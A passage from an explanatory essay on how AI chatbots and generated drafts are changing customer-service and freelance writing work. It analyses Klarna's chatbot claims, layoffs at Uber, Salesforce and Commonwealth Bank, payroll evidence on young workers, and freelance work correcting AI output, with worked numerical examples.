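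Some agents at Alibaba supervise an AI system that talks to customers directly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied a randomised trial of this arrangement with 647 agents in August 2024. The system handled only standard questions, in less than a tenth of all chats, and agents could take over at any time. Agents earned the same basic payment per chat whether they or the AI answered. Customers gave the AI's chats clearly lower ratings, but agents left their other customers waiting less often.

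## Chatbots that answer customers in place of agents

Unlike Alibaba, some companies let a chatbot deal with most customers alone and bring in a person only when it fails. The best-known example is the Swedish payment company Klarna, which announced in February 2024 that its chatbot was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Hogg, 2024, *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*).

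### How a chatbot handles a case

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's chatbot that a lamp arrived cracked and asks for the money back. A language model first identifies this as a refund request for a damaged item. The chatbot asks for the order number and checks that the customer placed the order. It then looks up the shop's returns policy, which allows refunds for damaged goods within 30 days, and the order record, which shows that the lamp cost $40 and arrived six days ago.

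Since the case fits the policy, the chatbot instructs the payment system to refund $40, tells the customer and closes the case. The shop can limit what the chatbot may do, for example by ruling out refunds above $100. The chatbot escalates a case (passes it to an agent) if the case exceeds the limit, the records contradict the customer's story or the customer asks for a person. Ideally, it includes a summary so that the customer doesn't have to start again.

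Some chatbots can only look up information. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) describes a test of Klarna's chatbot by the technology writer Gergely Orosz, who found that it repeated the company's documentation and soon handed him to a human. He called it a filter in front of customer support, though he praised it for not making things up. A chatbot that can only repeat documentation can explain the returns policy, but an agent still has to issue the refund.

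### Order status first, disputes last

"Where is my order?" is a nearly ideal question for a chatbot because thousands of customers ask it in almost the same words and the answer is in a single database. PYMNTS reports that L'Oréal lets customers of YSL Beauty and Kiehl's track their orders through AI. A refund is a little harder because the chatbot has to apply a rule and move money, but if it wrongly refunds a $40 lamp, the shop loses at most about $40.

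| Request | What it takes to answer | Likely cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Order status | The delivery record | A second message from the customer |
| Refund within the rules | The order, the policy and permission to pay | The price of the item |
| Disputed charge | Deciding whose account is right | The disputed amount, and perhaps the customer |
| Customer who can't repay a debt | Judging whether to make an exception | Hardship, and trouble with the regulator |
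| Case that no policy covers | Deciding what the policy should be | Hard to know in advance |

The formula for when a buyer keeps a writer also applies to customer support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's answer costs $5 and a chatbot's costs 50 cents, and that the chatbot is 3 percentage points more likely to be wrong. If a mistake about an order costs $10, the chatbot's expected cost, including its extra mistakes, is $0.50 + 0.03 × $10 = $0.80, much cheaper than the agent. If a mistake about a disputed charge costs $800, that expected cost rises to $24.50 and the agent is cheaper.

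A company can't avoid paying for its chatbot's mistakes by blaming the software. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer a made-up refund policy, the airline argued that it wasn't responsible, but it had to pay anyway.

Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* illustrates what work a company leaves to people. First-line teams handle simple complaints, and specialists take the complex or serious ones. If a customer is in difficulty because of an illness or a death in the family, agents can pause payments, waive fees or write off the debt. Klarna sometimes asks for evidence such as medical documents, but it trains its staff to rely mainly on what customers tell them and how they behave.

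A chatbot could follow the same guidelines. But once people found out which story gets a debt cancelled, they could try it on a chatbot repeatedly with almost no effort. A human agent may be no better at spotting a lie in one conversation, but would probably notice hearing the same story ten times in a week.

### What counts as resolved

Companies that sell or use chatbots often report the share of cases that the chatbot "resolved". The easiest way to measure this is to count every chat that ends without the customer asking for a person, but this includes chats where the customer gave up.

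Suppose 1,000 customers contact a chatbot. Of these, 300 ask for a person and 700 don't, so the company reports that the chatbot resolved 70% of cases. But 70 of the 700 gave up, and another 70 closed the chat and phoned the next day. The chatbot actually resolved 560 cases, or 56%, and agents have 370 cases to deal with instead of 300.

Klarna surveys customers after the conversation to find out whether their reason for getting in touch was dealt with. This is a better measure than the number of closed chats, although people who left in frustration may not fill in the survey. The company also reported 25% fewer repeat enquiries after it introduced the chatbot. This is decent evidence that the answers were useful, but customers who give up also reduce the number of repeat enquiries.

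Comparisons with human agents can also make a chatbot look better than it is. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski says customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with people, but the chatbot probably gets easier questions. Suppose half of all questions are easy, and agents satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 60% of those with hard ones, for an average of 75%. A chatbot that answers only easy questions and satisfies 75% of those customers would match the agents' average, even though agents would satisfy 90% of customers with the same questions.

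Klarna reported that an average conversation took two minutes instead of 11, but some of that difference may just reflect which customers ended up talking to the chatbot.

### Klarna's 700 agents never worked for Klarna

Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna had no customer service agents of its own and bought the work from large outsourcing companies. These companies had provided about 3,000 agents on average and now needed to provide a little over 2,000. The $40 million that Klarna expected to gain in 2024 was the difference between its budget for these suppliers and what it now planned to spend on them.

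A chatbot that handled two-thirds of the chats replaced about a quarter of the agents (700 of 3,000, or 23%). Agents also answer the phone, and the chats that a chatbot can finish tend to be short. Suppose a team gets 70 simple cases that take four minutes each and 30 hard ones that take 15, a total of 730 minutes. A chatbot that takes over 67 of the simple cases saves 268 minutes, so it handles two-thirds of the cases but only 37% of the work. The average case that reaches an agent then takes 14 minutes, up from 7.3.

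The figure of 700 agents is Klarna's own conversion of chats into people, and it is hard to check. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* puts the first month's total at 2.3 million conversations, or about 3,300 for each of the 700. An agent working 160 hours a month would have to finish 20 chats an hour, which at 11 minutes each means handling almost four at once all day. The total therefore probably includes many chats that would have taken an agent little or no time, such as those the chatbot passed on to an agent and questions customers wouldn't have bothered to ask a person.

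In May 2025 Siemiatkowski admitted to Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers to know that they could always reach a human. News outlets treated this as a reversal, and Finextra wrote that Klarna was "rowing back".

The change was much smaller than that suggests. Ivanova reports that Klarna had two new freelance agents at the time. They were part of a pilot that let people choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden, an arrangement Siemiatkowski compared to Uber. Pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. A spokesperson said that Klarna was still "AI-first" and, apart from these freelancers, was still not replacing people who left.

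The chatbot's workload grew even as Klarna added some human support. That November, Siemiatkowski said that the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents, 22% more than the original 700, and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Sacra puts the figure at more than 850 agents in early 2026.

Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment" and pointed to customers who complained of generic answers. GPA adds that Klarna reportedly laid off service representatives who knew the company well, but this is hard to reconcile with Siemiatkowski's statement that none of the agents were employees. Nobody has published what happened to the people represented by the 700 figure. Their employers may have dismissed them or moved them to other clients.

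Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports that revenue grew by 27% in a year while operating costs grew by 16%, and attributes this partly to AI. These figures suggest that Klarna has little financial reason to return to human support on its previous scale, but they don't show how well the chatbot works, because operating costs also include marketing and many other expenses.

### Cuts at Uber and Salesforce, and one that a bank withdrew

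On 22 July 2026, Uber cut 10% of its customer service jobs and gave AI as one of several reasons. The Star's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report, notes that this was the first time Uber had linked layoffs to AI. Uber doesn't publish the department's size, so the number of jobs cut is unknown. It also told the department's remote employees to move near an office.

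The memo to staff gives AI a smaller role than the headline does. Megha Yethadka, who runs the department, wrote that it had become "too complex and siloed" and that Uber couldn't scale the technology "on top of fragmented processes". By this account, Uber was reorganising so that it could use AI more later, and the chatbots hadn't yet made a tenth of the staff unnecessary. Six weeks later Uber announced it would cut more than 3,000 of its 34,000 jobs across the company. Nusca (2026), in *Uber will lay off more than 3,000 staffers*, quotes a memo in which the chief executive blames layers of management and fragmented responsibilities. Since Uber gave much the same reason for both cuts, it might well have made the first one without AI.

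Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that AI had allowed the company to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of these people to other departments, such as sales, and no longer needed to replace all the support engineers who left. That leaves most of the reduction of about 4,000 unaccounted for. Salesforce sells the software it credits with the reduction, so it had a commercial reason to make the effect sound large.

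In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank workers' union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts.

Its own figure of 2,000 calls a week didn't justify cutting 45 jobs. If a call takes ten minutes, that is 333 hours of work, enough for about nine full-time agents. At 20 minutes a call, it would be enough for about 18.

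### One organisation in five has cut staff because of AI

These companies made the news partly because their cuts were unusual. The research company Gartner surveyed 275 customer service leaders, and only 21% said their organisation had reduced the number of human agents because of AI, about the same as in Gartner's earlier survey (Gibson, 2026, *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*). In those organisations, the average reduction over the previous 18 months was 16.7%.

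If the organisations were all the same size, AI would have eliminated about 3.5% of their agents' jobs in a year and a half (0.21 × 16.7%). The true figure could be higher or lower, because a bank with 10,000 agents counts as much in the survey as a shop with ten.

| What organisations did | Share of leaders |
|---|---|
| Moved agents to other roles within customer service | 71% |
| Froze hiring | 45% |
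| Moved agents to other parts of the business | 39% |
| Reduced the number of agents because of AI | 21% |
| Used forced reductions | 20% |
| Rehired people after earlier reductions | 7% |
| Plan to rehire within 18 months | 11% |

Only organisations that had cut staff could rehire, so the 7% that did are a larger share of those that could. If they all belong to the 21% that cut staff because of AI, a third of that group has already brought some people back. The share may be lower, because some could have been reversing older cuts unrelated to AI. The results also don't show how many people each organisation rehired.

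Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. Its analyst Kathy Ross blames companies for cutting staff based on what they expect from AI, before it has shown that it can do the work. Gartner advises companies on such decisions, so it benefits if companies think they are difficult, but Commonwealth Bank's experience fits her explanation.

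### How a hiring freeze shrinks a workforce

In the survey, the 45% of respondents who froze hiring may account for the most job losses. With about 60% of agents leaving each year, a team of 100 that replaced nobody would shrink to 63 in six months and 40 in a year. In practice it would shrink more slowly, because new agents tend to leave soonest and a team that isn't hiring has fewer and fewer of them.

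It is therefore odd that more than twice as many leaders reported a freeze as reported a reduction because of AI. Some freezes may be recent or apply only to certain jobs, and some leaders may not attribute the resulting losses to AI. Emily Potosky, another Gartner analyst, expects the effects to take time.

A hiring freeze can shrink a workforce substantially even when people leave less often, as happened at Klarna itself. Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024) reports that the number of employees fell by 22% in a year, to 3,500, mostly because the company didn't replace people who left. At that rate, a workforce would halve in less than three years.

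HRreview's *AI halved Klarna workforce without layoffs, says chief* reports that Klarna's workforce fell from 7,400 to about 3,000. The headline overstates AI's role. Klarna laid off about 800 people in 2022, before it had a chatbot, because investors had become more cautious. A spokesperson told Hogg that AI did not directly explain the fall in headcount in 2023. Since the support agents worked for suppliers, these figures leave out most of the people whose work the chatbot took over.

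A hiring freeze is much better for employees than a layoff. Siemiatkowski says that Klarna has also used some of its savings to pay the remaining staff more. The people who would have been hired lose out, but they don't appear in any count of layoffs, and most of them never learn that they missed a job.

### Young workers in the payroll data

If companies stop hiring beginners, the number of young employees should fall first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for such a decline in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study based on the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. They grouped occupations by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each group by age.

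"Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a paper first released in August 2025, estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed ones since companies began to use generative AI widely. A revision in November raised the estimate to 16%. In customer service and programming, two of the paper's main examples, employment fell among the youngest workers while it held steady or grew among older ones.

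This is compatible with the study of the AI assistant in the previous section, in which new agents gained most, because an assistant makes a beginner more productive only if the company still hires one. Chatbots take over password resets and order questions, the work new agents used to start with. Beginners with an assistant also learn faster, so a company needs fewer people in training at any time.

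The main criticism of the study is that the same pattern could have appeared without AI. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic were already cutting back. These companies employ many young people in occupations exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tried to rule this out by comparing workers at the same company in the same month, so that a bad year for the company affects both groups. The decline remained, even when they left out technology companies. This makes interest rates a less likely explanation, but a company that needs to save money may still cut beginners' office jobs before other jobs.

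The comparison can't rule out offshoring as another possible cause of the decline in support jobs. If a company moves its simplest calls from Ohio to Manila, young agents disappear from its American payroll just as they would if a chatbot had taken the calls. The study is therefore better evidence that young Americans are losing support jobs than that chatbots are the reason.

### Call centres in the Philippines and India

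The agents with the most to lose from chatbots mostly work outside the United States. Outsourcing companies in the Philippines employ about 1.8 million people, many of them in call centres. Reuters reported in October 2025 that India's call centres and similar back offices employed 1.65 million. They had added fewer than 17,000 people in each of the previous two years, compared with 177,000 in 2021–22. That is growth of about 1% a year in an industry that used to hire many graduates. The end of the pandemic boom probably explains part of the slowdown.

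Low wages give agents some protection from being replaced by chatbots. Suppose a chatbot costs $1 per case, an agent in Manila $2 and an agent in Ohio $6. Replacing the agent in Ohio saves five times as much as replacing the one in Manila, so a company that looks only at cost would start in Ohio. An AI assistant can even help outsourcing centres win work from more expensive countries by improving their agents' English.

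But companies often keep difficult cases at home and send the simple, repetitive ones abroad, which chatbots handle best. Outsourced work is also easier to stop. Klarna could do without 700 agents by buying fewer hours from its suppliers, with no need for a redundancy programme. The suppliers then had to find other clients for these agents or let them go. So many agents leave each year that a large supplier could absorb the loss within months by hiring fewer people.

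Graduates in Manila or Bangalore find it harder to get a first job, much as young Americans do, even if nobody loses a job. National layoff statistics in the Philippines, India and the United States would not show this.

### The work that reaches a person

Human agents are left mostly with cases escalated from chatbots. In the earlier example, the average case agents handled took almost twice as long once the chatbot had taken the simple ones. Some customers are already angry after spending ten minutes arguing with a chatbot. An agent who used to alternate between angry customers and people who had forgotten their password now gets mostly angry customers.

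Employers have to change how they measure this work. Bonuses often still depend on the number of cases solved per hour, so an agent who used to solve eight an hour and now gets only hard ones will miss the target without having become any worse at the job. Agents also need more authority to grant exceptions, because a customer whom the chatbot has refused under the normal rules gains nothing from a person who can only repeat them. Klarna's agents, for example, can write off a debt.

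As chatbots take over the easy questions, the remaining jobs should become more skilled and perhaps better paid, though there isn't good evidence on agents' pay yet. Employers also have the problem of finding people who can do these jobs, because experienced agents learned the products by answering easy questions for months. Freelance writers are losing the same kind of beginners' work. More than half of the leaders in Gartner's survey have hired specialists to support their AI projects, but they don't replace agents who know what to do when a customer's case fits none of the rules.

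Human support may also become something that customers pay for. Siemiatkowski promised in 2025 that there would always be a human for anyone who wanted one. Sacra now describes human help at Klarna as "VIP treatment" reserved for complicated cases, valuable moments and premium members. Klarna had two million paying members in mid-2026, out of 120 million active customers. If only those members could easily reach a person, human agents would serve fewer than 2% of customers, plus anyone whose problem the chatbot couldn't solve.

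## Paid work correcting and finishing AI drafts

Some freelancers now get texts and images that a client started with AI and couldn't finish. Listings for this work on Freelancer.com rose 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760 worldwide, according to a Guardian report summarised in Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*. The numbers come from the marketplace's internal data and cover listings tagged with phrases such as "correct AI", "AI hallucination" and "AI error". The tags probably catch some unrelated jobs, such as repairing a faulty chatbot, and miss listings from clients who ask for editing without mentioning that ChatGPT wrote the draft.

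Upwork also reports 70% more jobs fixing AI output than a year earlier, and Fiverr reports that searches for "AI cleanup" grew more than 20-fold between 2023 and 2026. But searches don't always lead to orders, and the Fiverr count started low because few clients had AI drafts to clean up in 2023.

### A small market that grows quickly

If 10,760 is the total for those eleven months and 87% is the increase over an earlier period of the same length, the earlier total was about 5,750. Freelancer.com gained about 5,000 clean-up listings, then, which is few for a marketplace of its size. TechRadar's *Clients are increasingly looking for unique human creativity* cites a Freelancer.com index based on more than 251,000 projects from a single quarter. At that rate the site would get about 920,000 projects in eleven months, and clean-up would make up 1.2% of them.

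The 5,000 extra listings for clean-up work probably don't make up for the loss of writing jobs. On Upwork, content writing's share of postings fell by half a percentage point between early 2025 and early 2026. A loss of the same size on Freelancer.com would be about 4,600 projects in eleven months. The new listings would offset that only if nearly all of them were for writers, but the largest category is graphic design, followed by video editing, then proofreading and content writing. If a quarter of the new listings are for text, writers would gain 1,250 jobs, well short of the estimated loss.

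Freelancer.com may not have lost writing jobs as fast as Upwork. Its index showed that postings for writers rose in the second quarter of 2025, and that communications jobs, which include editing manuscripts, rose by 25%. But these figures cover only one quarter and come from a company that wants to attract freelancers, whereas the decline on Upwork has lasted for years.

### What correcting a draft involves

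Suppose the heat pump company's marketing manager has a model write the 900-word article for customers and then pays a freelancer to "make it sound human". The manager is thinking of style, but the freelancer may have to do four different jobs.

**Checking facts and sources** is usually slower for a corrector than for the person who did the research, because that person still has the sources open. The corrector starts with a claim, such as a subsidy of $2,000, and has to find its source. The page that the model cites may not exist or may give a different amount. If the subsidy ended last year, the corrector also has to cut the paragraph that recommends applying for it.

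Removing stock phrasing is quicker. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), 18 professional writers edited 1,057 paragraphs, mostly fiction, generated by three models of that time. They made about eight edits per paragraph of 205 words. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary explanation for 18% and clichés for 17%. Although the models were instructed to avoid clichés, the word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of their texts. The writers took around three hours to edit a batch of 25 paragraphs, or a little under a minute per edit. At that speed, the style edits in the heat pump article would take about half an hour.

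Restoring a voice takes information that the draft doesn't contain. In one of Chakrabarty and colleagues' examples, a model describes a father and daughter at their regular restaurant, where the chef's eyes twinkle beneath a stern brow. The editor cut the description of the eyes and explained that the two have eaten there together since the mother died. An editor can invent such a detail in fiction, but if the text is a real person's speech or memoir, the editor has to ask that person for it, and a clean-up job often doesn't include an interview.

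To restructure an AI draft, a freelancer has to decide what the text is for. A model may give six aspects of heat pumps 150 words each when customers mainly want to know what one costs to run. Moving that section to the top is easy, but the freelancer then has to cut other parts, find out more about running costs and rewrite the transitions.

How much correction an AI draft needs depends heavily on the kind of text. In a randomised experiment reported in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), researchers edited abstracts of scientific papers. Those who didn't know where the abstracts came from changed the AI-written ones less than the human-written ones, and reviewers were about as likely to accept either kind. In interviews, participants said they simplified the AI text but rearranged the human text to change its emphasis. Abstracts are a favourable case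 because they have a fixed form and the model can take every fact from the paper. For other writing, *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) cites later work by Chakrabarty, who found that AI text needs much the same kinds of edits as human text but far more of them.

### When it is quicker to start again

Correcting a draft saves time only if

reading time + number of problems × time per problem < time to write from nothing

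If the heat pump article takes two hours to write from scratch, reading the AI draft takes 15 minutes and fixing each serious problem takes six minutes, correcting the draft is faster only if it has 17 or fewer serious problems. A draft with ten takes 75 minutes to read and correct. One with 25 takes two and three-quarter hours, so the freelancer would do better to write a new article and use the draft only as a brief.

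*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the quality of the draft matters. The 30 participants wrote audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video. On easy videos, they took 38 minutes without a draft, 30 minutes with a poor AI draft and 14 minutes with a good one. The same model wrote both kinds of draft, but for the good ones it had professional guidelines and information about the rest of the video. A client who gives the model better instructions can therefore save a freelancer more time than one who sends a draft made with a one-line prompt.

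Even poor drafts saved the participants some time on average, although some freelancers would rather start again. The participants had never done this work before. Professionals write faster from scratch, so the limit in the formula is lower for them. The professional describer who advised the study said that some of the poor drafts, particularly for a neuroscience video, would need deleting entirely. Nobody in the experiment described the hard videos from scratch, so it can't show whether starting again would have been faster.

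An AI draft can also make the final text worse. Do and colleagues found that participants sometimes kept its wording and missed subtle mistakes. Similarly, the translators in Sarti and colleagues' experiment left swapped numbers in fluent sentences.

### Why clients offer too little

The freelancers in the Guardian's report complain that clients expect repairs to be quick and cheap. Todd Van Linda, an illustrator in Florida who charges $65 an hour, turned down an offer of about $500 to fix 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book. The client thought each picture would take 15 minutes, which would have worked out to $133 to $154 an hour. But another freelancer, Nathan McConnell, spent two to three hours on each card of an AI-generated tarot deck whose figures had extra fingers and two left feet. At two hours a picture, Van Linda would have earned $17 to $19 an hour.

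Clients can easily underestimate the work left in an AI draft. Fluent sentences and a heading every 150 words make it look nearly finished, and clients who need help with it may not see what is wrong. A client who thinks a $300 article is 70% done will probably consider $90 fair for the rest. But if checking and restructuring the draft take 60% as long as writing the article from scratch, the freelancer should get $180.

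Competition between freelancers makes the problem worse. The average project on Freelancer.com attracted 54 bids in 2025, 8% more than the year before. When dozens of freelancers guess how long it will take to correct a draft and the client picks the cheapest bid, the winner has often underestimated the work as badly as the client did.

Clients may also pay less simply because AI did part of the work. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies in which 4,956 people consistently paid less to workers who had used AI, whether the money was real or hypothetical and whatever they thought of the quality. They believed that these workers had made less effort and contributed fewer of the main ideas. Workers who kept the creative part of the task for themselves recovered most of the difference. A freelancer who corrects a client's AI draft contributes hardly any of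 its main ideas, so the penalty could be larger for this work. But it may not apply, because the workers in these studies used AI themselves, and a client who made the draft can't accuse the freelancer of taking a shortcut.

Van Linda charges by the hour, so the client pays more if the draft is worse than it looks. The client may then go elsewhere, though Van Linda says people unhappy with their AI pictures have since come to him for hand-drawn ones.

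### The adoption bind

Freelancers use the same models as their clients. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers about this between May and August 2025. Most were students who worked in design, software, or marketing and writing. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups.

Eleven of the 16 thought the replacement would affect somebody else. Five said it would be people with fewer skills, three said it would be basic tasks such as short essays and banners, and three named another field. A web developer said that AI was very bad for graphic design and content writing but that web work was still in high demand. In Demirci and colleagues' data, however, postings for software work had already fallen by about a fifth. A former graphic designer had moved into academic writing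 because AI could do basic design tasks. If that means the kind of essays that Kenyans wrote for foreign students, the move offered little protection from AI.

Hasan calls the freelancers' position an "adoption bind". Each of them adopts AI to stay employable, but when rivals and clients have it too, the price of the work falls. A writer who needs five hours for a $100 article, or three hours with AI, faces these choices if competition pushes the fee down by as much as the hours:

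| Writer's hourly pay | Rivals don't use AI (fee $100) | Rivals use AI (fee $60) |
|---|---|---|
| Writer doesn't use AI | $20 | $12 |
| Writer uses AI | $33 | $20 |

Using AI pays better in both columns, so everyone adopts it and ends up back at $20 an hour. Each now needs more orders to fill the same working week. The fee might fall less where few people can do the work, such as translating from German into Irish.

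Some interviewees described such price cuts. The former graphic designer said that his community had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, and that people now charged $1 to $3. But he blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva. Israt Jahan, who works in search optimisation and social media, said that clients offer less and explain, "I can do this with AI, too," a claim that can lower the price even if it is wrong.

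Hasan says the bind is a proposition from interviews, not a measured effect. Only three of the 30 interviewees described pressure on prices, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered what they charged. Most were young people whom Hasan found through personal networks and Facebook groups. Hasan suggests testing the idea by tracking the price of the same task over time and the share of jobs that new accounts win.

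Some market data are consistent with this. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) measured how well Upwork freelancers' profiles and hourly rates predict demand from clients. After ChatGPT's release, profiles became less important and price more important in the categories most exposed to AI, relative to the others. This would be expected if clients think anyone with ChatGPT can do the job and therefore pick the cheapest person.

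Another explanation is that clients learn less from profiles than they used to because AI now helps to write them. The same has happened with applications. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studies Freelancer.com's tool for writing cover letters, which appeared in April 2023. Within months, applicants had used it for 16.8% of all letters in two large fields, and there is some evidence that it helped them get replies. But a letter tailored to the job helps an applicant stand out only while most other letters are not tailored.

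### Do people who only check lose their skills?

Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that clean-up work harms freelancers even when it gives them an income. Clients generate routine work themselves, notice or hear complaints that it reads like AI, and hire someone to correct it for less than they used to pay for an original. Freelancers mostly learn through paid work, and they now spend that time correcting a machine's mistakes instead of practising writing. Clients also think almost anyone can do this work, which lowers its price further. When AI drafts no longer need correction, these freelancers will have lost their old skill without gaining another that clients will pay for.

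*From Producing to Validating* is a workshop position paper, not an empirical study of skill. Rajpal draws on unpublished interviews with an unstated number of freelancers and on two cases, translation and programming. Both cases show that work has shifted from producing to checking, and the lower rates in translation are well documented, but neither case shows that post-editors have become worse translators. Post-editors still compare two languages all day, and a few years of that may preserve more skill than Rajpal expects.

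The closest experimental support comes from *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), in which people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. People asked more often when help was cheaper. Those who had asked did worse once the help was gone, and those who had worked more out for themselves improved more. People who find the puzzles hard may ask for help more often and improve less, although Wu and colleagues tried to account for differences in initial ability. The participants were also asking an AI for solutions, which is different from looking for mistakes in them.

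Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found the opposite for writing. People who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more than those who practised without it, although most people asked had expected the tool to make learners worse at writing alone. Just looking at an example revised by AI worked equally well, so learners apparently benefit from seeing a better version of a text.

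This result is encouraging for a beginner who writes a draft and asks a model to improve it. It's less relevant to clean-up work, where the freelancer has to improve a bad draft from the model. Cover letters are also short and formulaic, so the result shows little about whether someone can learn from a model how to structure a report or notice an implausible figure.

Whether checking AI drafts weakens a skill probably depends on how much of the old work it includes. Rebuilding an article around a new argument is still writing, but replacing "unspoken" and "a sense of" in forty product texts a day isn't. Most of the edits by the writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study were small, with 74% replacing one phrase with another of similar length and only 8% adding something substantial.

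### Who will check if nobody learns by drafting?

Companies still hire experienced editors. Collins (2026), in *Smart companies are hiring real, human, experienced writers. Why?*, counted 854 open jobs in content, brand, social media and similar work at 426 companies, mostly in the software industry. Of these, 152 were at director level or above. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, wanted a senior editor to "own editorial quality end to end". Collins's firm has an interest in editorial work, and without a count from earlier years we can't tell whether hiring has increased. But the listings do show that even AI companies are hiring people who can tell good writing from average writing.

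Freelancers such as Swiss post-editors who work without an agency can also earn well by correcting AI output if they have the right clients. AI-related projects on Upwork have larger budgets than other projects there. Most of this work goes to people who learned their trade before generative AI was available.

Beginners used to learn on low-paid jobs. The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs* reports that entry-level projects fell from 15% of Upwork's postings to less than 9%, while total postings fell by about 9% in 2025. If both changes happened over the same year, the number of entry-level projects fell by around 45%. In 2023, by contrast, Teutloff and colleagues had found no clear sign that work shrank faster for novices than for veterans. Either beginners have lost work faster than veterans since then, or clients now ask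 for experience on jobs they used to give to anyone.

It makes sense for any single client to use an AI draft instead of hiring a beginner. Suppose a beginner's article costs $100 and needs $60 of an editor's time, while an AI draft costs $2 and needs the same editing. The beginner improves by writing the article, but the benefit goes to whoever hires them two years later. A publisher with permanent staff might still pay the extra $98 to train an editor it hopes to keep, but a client on Upwork has no reason to.

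Beginners can practise without being hired, and Lira and colleagues' results suggest that AI could make this practice more effective. But beginners still need money to live on while they practise. Of Hasan's 30 freelancers, 18 supported their families fully or in part, and they learned new tools in their own time. Unpaid practice favours people with savings or well-off parents, as unpaid internships in publishing have long done.

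A shortage of checkers isn't certain, because models may need less checking by then. If 5% of experienced writers leave each year and nobody replaces them, 60% remain after ten years. If demand for correction halves over the same period, there will still be enough writers to do it. Kym Dunbar, an Australian writer and editor, told the Guardian that she expects much of the work of making AI text sound human to disappear within five to ten years. Fact-checking may last longer than removing clichés, and it is where clients most need someone who has done the research before and knows where errors are likely.

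### Writers who train the models

Companies that build AI models also pay writers to write sample answers, choose the better of two replies or grade a text against a list of criteria. The companies use the results to train or test their models.

Advertised pay varies widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For English-language roles, the median rate was $12 an hour on the lowest-paying platform, OpenTrain AI, and $160 on the highest-paying, Alignerr. Not all of these roles are for writers, and platforms that hire in poorer countries tend to pay less. But even for jobs open to Americans, the highest-paying platform typically offers more than four times as much as the lowest-paying one for the same kind of work. A writer who also knows medicine or law can look for specialist roles, for which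 the median advertised rates on some platforms are $180 and $141 an hour. Actual earnings also depend on hours, and someone who gets three hours of work a week earns little even at a high rate.

The writers who edited paragraphs for Chakrabarty and colleagues earned $100 per batch, or about $33 an hour. The busiest edited 125 paragraphs in two and a half months, for $500. Chakrabarty and colleagues then gave models examples of the edits and had them correct AI text by themselves. The examples came from a set of 146 edited paragraphs, for which the writers had earned about $600. When the writers compared the results, they preferred other writers' corrections to the models' corrections, but preferred the models' corrections to the uncorrected text.
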